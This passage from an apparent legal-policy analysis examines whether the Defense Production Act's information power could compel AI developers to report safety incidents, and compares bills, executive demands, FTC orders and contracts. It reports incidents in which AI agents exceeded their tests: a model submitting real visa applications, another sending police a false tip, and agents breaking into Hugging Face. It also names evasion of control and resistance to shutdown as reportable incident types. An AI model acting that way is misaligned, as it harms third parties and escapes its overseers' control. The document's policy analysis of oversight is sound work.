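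A government lawyer would argue that a specific rule about section 705 should prevail over a general rule about the whole title. If section 705 expired with the rest of the title, the language giving it two more years would have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

A company's lawyer would point to a 2003 law in which Congress amended both section 705 and the sunset clause. Congress added the sentence on industry studies to section 705 and the liability protection to the sunset clause's list of exceptions, but left section 705 off that list. The government could reply that section 705 didn't need to be listed, because its own text already extends the power for two years after the Act expires.

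The government probably has the better argument that the power survives, but it would find it harder to show that a new AI survey is a proper use of that power. The information still has to serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA, and little of the DPA remains to be administered after a lapse. Officials could reasonably inspect a factory's books to see whether it had honored an old rated order. In the 1950s, the extra time to gather information would have helped price investigators examine old sales after price controls had ended.

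A new study of what AI developers could supply to the military in 2028 is less like that kind of winding up. The government's best reply is that the 2003 sentence includes industry studies in the president's authority "under this section", with no exception for the final two years.

If BIS sent a survey on 10 December and the DPA lapsed the next day, it would therefore have a decent case for insisting on answers. If it sent the survey in January, a developer could plausibly refuse and wait for Congress to act. A new quarterly reporting rule would be harder still to defend, because the DPA's general power to issue regulations is in section 704, which does not continue after the lapse. BIS would have to rely on the words "by regulation" in section 705.

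The sunset clause also preserves any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" before the expiry date. That wording applies to rated contracts but probably not to surveys, because a company does not enter into a duty the government imposes on it.

### What the House bill would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the statute to 30 September 2031, ending this uncertainty until then. The House committee vote was unanimous, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The annual defense authorization act is a likely route for the bill's provisions, because Congress used it to extend the DPA in 2018 and December 2025.

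H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, both for people who refuse to answer and for people who leak the answers. It would also bar the president from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness.

The higher fine may matter less than it appears. Federal sentencing law already allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization for crimes of this grade, unless the statute creating the crime expressly exempts it, which Section 705 does not. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the $10,000 figure has been out of date for decades. Either way, the fine would be trivial for a leading AI developer.

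The ban on personal information would affect only a few AI questions. BIS could still ask how many people have access to a model's weights. It might not be able to ask which employees with access had recently resigned and why, although MIRI wanted reports to cover such departures. BIS could ask about the qualifications of red-team testers as long as it did not collect identifying details.

The bill would also create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, the group of agencies that coordinates use of the statute. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to study and analyze how they affect activities essential to national defense. AI is the first of six fields it would have to consider. Creating the subcommittee would not itself establish a reporting system, but a request from it would give BIS a much better reason to survey AI developers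 than BIS had in 2024. A developer would have difficulty arguing in court that AI is unrelated to defense production after Congress had set up a body to study the connection.

A less noticed part of the bill would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. This would help BIS justify the biological questions, which fit the current statute worst. BIS could describe a study of the country's pandemic readiness as a study of national defense, and ask developers whether their models make an engineered outbreak more likely. It would still have to explain why that question belongs in a study of what industry can supply.

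The bill does not settle the main dispute. The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no new wording on whether safety tests count as part of an industry study, or whether BIS can demand regular reports for such a study.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Two events in 2026 showed how the government might use the DPA on AI companies or try to do without it. The first was a February dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic.

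The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until the end of the month to agree. He threatened to compel it under the DPA or label it a risk to the military's supply chain if it did not. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since using the DPA implied that Claude was essential to national defense, while the label implied that its maker was a danger.

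The DPA threat reportedly rested on Title I. Section 705 would have been useless because the Pentagon wanted the product, not information about it. Even under Title I, the Pentagon might have been demanding either the existing model without Anthropic's limits on its use, or a model retrained without its safeguards. The first is at least an order for something the company already sells. The second would be much harder to justify, because it would require Anthropic to make a new product it did not want to make.

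Anthropic did not give in. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth carried out his other threat, which Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon did not invoke the DPA, so the dispute produced no ruling on how far Title I applies to AI.

Biden's use of section 705 helped both sides in this argument. As Rozenshtein pointed out, it weakened any claim that the DPA does not cover AI. But Biden had only required companies to report information. Anthropic could say that even a president who read the DPA broadly had used its mildest power, and that leading Republicans had called that use illegal. A Republican administration would have looked inconsistent defending a far more intrusive use.

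The dispute also gives developers more reason to be wary of future surveys. A survey about computing clusters, customers and spare capacity would give the Pentagon most of the information it needed to draft a Title I order. The DPA also allowed this use of survey answers in 2024, but a company could have considered it unlikely then.

H.R. 7688 would reduce that worry slightly. It would allow Title I orders only during a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Because presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once, the new condition might not stop a determined administration. The bill would not add an emergency requirement to section 705.

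### The October 2026 demand

The second event was about reporting. Until October, Trump's approach to AI developers was voluntary. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients that the security program he created in June was optional, although closer federal attention might create "new expectations". On 29 September the White House released another executive order and an agreement with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Six leading developers joined the accord, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. To carry it out, the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

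Within days, the task force had to deal with an incident. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and itself reported them to the government.

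On 9 October the task force responded with a statement to every company in the field, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place. It said the process "is not optional" and that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate fixes.

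The statement does not name a statute. The only source of obligation it mentions is a memorandum of understanding that Trump had "secured" with the leading American developers. The statement does not specify a penalty, define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or identify the office that should receive the reports.

A memorandum of understanding is a weak basis for a universal duty. Such documents usually record intentions, and a court would enforce one only if its wording showed that both sides meant to be bound. Even then, it would bind only the companies that signed it, whereas the task force addressed "all companies". For a developer that had not signed, the task force's statement was a request, although it was worded as an order. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these firms.

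#### From October to December

The task force then started on the parts it had left out. At its first formal meeting, about a week after the statement, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and other incidents. The next day three federal agencies, including NIST, published practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models. Hoefer notes that these practices are voluntary. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force also has a 120-day deadline, which falls early in 2027.

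Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarizes the task force's recommendations on cyberattacks that use AI. By late November, the task force wanted agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also wanted clearer reporting rules with less overlap. These recommendations are mainly for companies that get attacked, so they don't withdraw the October demand on developers. But they suggest that the task force expects leniency to produce more reports than the threat of punishment would.

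Prosecutors could not have charged a developer under the October statement alone for hiding an incident in early December. The developer would have angered the government and perhaps lost contracts, and it might have broken some other law, depending on what its model had done.

### Could section 705 fill the gap?

Section 705 could support part of the October demand. The government can use it to make every developer disclose incidents, including companies that never joined the accord, and can prosecute anyone who willfully refuses.

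BIS would be asking how a product failed, which is an ordinary question about a supplier and fits the power better than some of Biden's questions did. The 2011 telecommunications survey is a precedent for asking about security incidents, and a military customer needs to know whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions.

The form of the demand is more of a problem. BIS's surveys cover past activity and have a deadline. A duty to report each new incident as it happens would require a regulation that defines an incident precisely enough for a developer to know when it had one. An AI agent may take thousands of small unauthorized steps in a week of testing, most of them harmless. If officials find urgent and compelling circumstances, the DPA lets them issue a temporary regulation without first holding the 30-day comment period, then take comments before making it final. A string of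 break-ins by AI agents might well qualify.

The task force would also need help from the Commerce Department, which holds the delegated job of analyzing industry. Clayton's co-chairs are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and Michael, none of whom works there. The simplest solution would be for the Pentagon to ask BIS for the survey and pay for it. Writing only to the six companies in the accord might not avoid the paperwork clearance. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally covers requests to ten or more people, but federal regulations presume that a request to all or most of an industry reaches ten.

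The task force asked for more than disclosure. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary AI company, has not joined the accord, and one of its agents breaks into a hospital supplier's computers during a test. The table shows what a president could do under section 705 about each October demand.

| October demand | Could section 705 require it? |
|---|---|
| Tell the government immediately | Yes, if BIS issues a regulation that sets a deadline |
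| Tell the supplier | No |
| Tell the public | No |
| Repair the damage | No |
| Prevent a repeat | No, though BIS could ask what Larkspur had done |
| Cooperate with investigators | Partly, through records, inspections and sworn testimony |

Section 705's confidentiality rules could make it harder to warn the supplier, because BIS could not share Larkspur's report unless Larkspur agreed or the Under Secretary lifted the protection. A reporting duty meant to protect victims would need a faster way to share that information.

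### Other ways to require reports

A new statute could do everything in the table. Members of Congress introduced one candidate, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June 2026. According to *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, developers of certain models would have to report serious incidents to Commerce within seven days of discovery. Incidents would include a model's attempts to evade control, gain unauthorized access or resist shutdown. For the most dangerous cases, Commerce would have to inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving a report. Fines could reach $2 million, which is 200 times the fine in section 705.

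The bill would solve the problem of purpose, because Commerce would no longer have to present safety reporting as a study of the industrial base. A seven-day deadline allows slower reporting than the "immediately" in the October statement, but it is specific enough for a company to comply with.

Congress could go further and require outside investigations, which section 705 allows only through the government's own inspectors. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that existing laws do not ensure such investigations. It cites the case of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's law. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent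 investigation. A federal law copied from either one would not ensure an outside investigation.

The Federal Trade Commission already has a power similar to section 705. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business, and in January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors and partners. The Commission does not have to show a connection to national defense, so it could ask about harm to consumers, such as a chatbot's effect on children, that would be hard to fit into a DPA survey. It can also publish its findings, though not trade secrets. Like BIS, it cannot use a request for information to make a company fix a problem. Because its chair is on the task force, the Commission would be an obvious alternative if the DPA lapsed.

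The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages voluntary sharing by protecting companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the September stopgap extended the law only to 11 December 2026. If Congress missed that deadline, companies would lose this protection on the same day that the government's power to compel answers under the DPA came into doubt.

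The accord offers an alternative. Clayton may allow the leading developers to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws. A long-standing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and fines them. An AI version could require its members to report incidents to one another, which would help a developer whose model had the same flaw. But brokers obey their regulator because federal law requires most of them to join it. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave the organization when membership became inconvenient.

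Contracts are the quickest way to get binding terms. An agency that buys access to a model can require the developer to report incidents within 24 hours, notify anyone affected, let outsiders test the model and fix the problems they find. Section 705 could compel only the incident reports. The agency also would not need to prove that its questions were part of an industry study, because the developer would have agreed to answer them. If the developer broke the contract, the agency could cancel it, sue for damages or, in a serious case, try to bar the company from federal business.

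These terms would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government. Their effect also depends on how much a developer wants the sale. In February, Anthropic risked its federal business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms.
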